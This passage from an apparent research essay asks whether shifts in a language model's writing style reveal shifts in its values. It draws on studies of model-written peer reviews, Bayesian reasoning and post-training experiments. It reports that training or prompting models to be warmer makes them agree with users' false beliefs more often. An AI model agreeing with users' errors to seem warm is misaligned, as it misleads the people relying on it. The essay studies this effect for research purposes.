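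The researchers also studied peer reviews, which can affect people's careers. For each of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, they compared a human review with one that a detector had classed as model-written. The model-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and less likely to comment on clarity. Their average score was 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews. A list of overused words would not reveal this difference in priorities.

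None of these experiments included a base model, so they can't show that post-training is responsible. It is a plausible cause of the neutral essays, because Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT on GPT-3.5's answers made models much more neutral.

### How far does the inference go?

Suppose someone knows only that a model's style has changed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that its values have changed too become:

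odds afterwards = odds before × P(style change | values changed) / P(style change | values unchanged)

Post-training changes the style of nearly every model, so common habits appear about as often in models whose values changed as in those whose values didn't. If 95% of models whose stances changed came to overuse "furthermore", and so did 90% of those whose stances didn't, finding that a model overuses the word would multiply the odds that its stances had changed by only 1.06. A habit that is rare among models with unchanged values is stronger evidence. The wellness voice may be such a habit, but two or three experiments aren't enough to estimate how much more common it is in models whose values changed.

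One argument for inferring a change in values from a change in style is that a single reward can change both. Rewarding thorough answers can make "furthermore" more common. Similarly, rewarding warm answers can make a model agree with users' mistakes more often, if its warm answers already did so more often than its cold ones.

Training can also change what a model does within each kind of answer. The "goblin" habit spread beyond the prompt under which OpenAI had rewarded it, so a reward can affect behaviour outside the setting where developers apply it. The profanity and music experiments suggest that the effects of training can also spread from wording or taste to judgement. This is most likely when a style is typical of a recognisable kind of person, as swearing and snobbery are. It is less likely with a preference for "underscore" over "show", which suggests little more than that the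 writer is an academic.

A change in style doesn't necessarily show a change in values, since a filter that deletes every em dash changes a model's style but none of its stances. Prompts can come close to this. A request can bring back a dialect that a chat model no longer uses by default, which fits the view that much of post-training's effect on style is superficial. But a prompt that changes style can also change values. Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to make two models warmer, and when users stated false beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other. The errors rose less consistently than after training.

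A model's values can also change with little sign of it in its style. The economics answers shifted GPT-4.1's politics even though they were in ChatGPT's usual tone, so a reader looking for unusual wording would have noticed little. Finding out whether a model's values have changed therefore requires testing them directly, preferably with forced choices as well as free answers.

To test how closely style and values are linked in ordinary post-training, researchers could start from one SFT checkpoint and run DPO separately on pairs that take the same stance in different styles and on pairs that take opposite stances in the same style. Measuring both style and stances after each run would show how much training on one changes the other. Bhatia and colleagues covered much of the second case with synthetic pairs, but they measured only stances.
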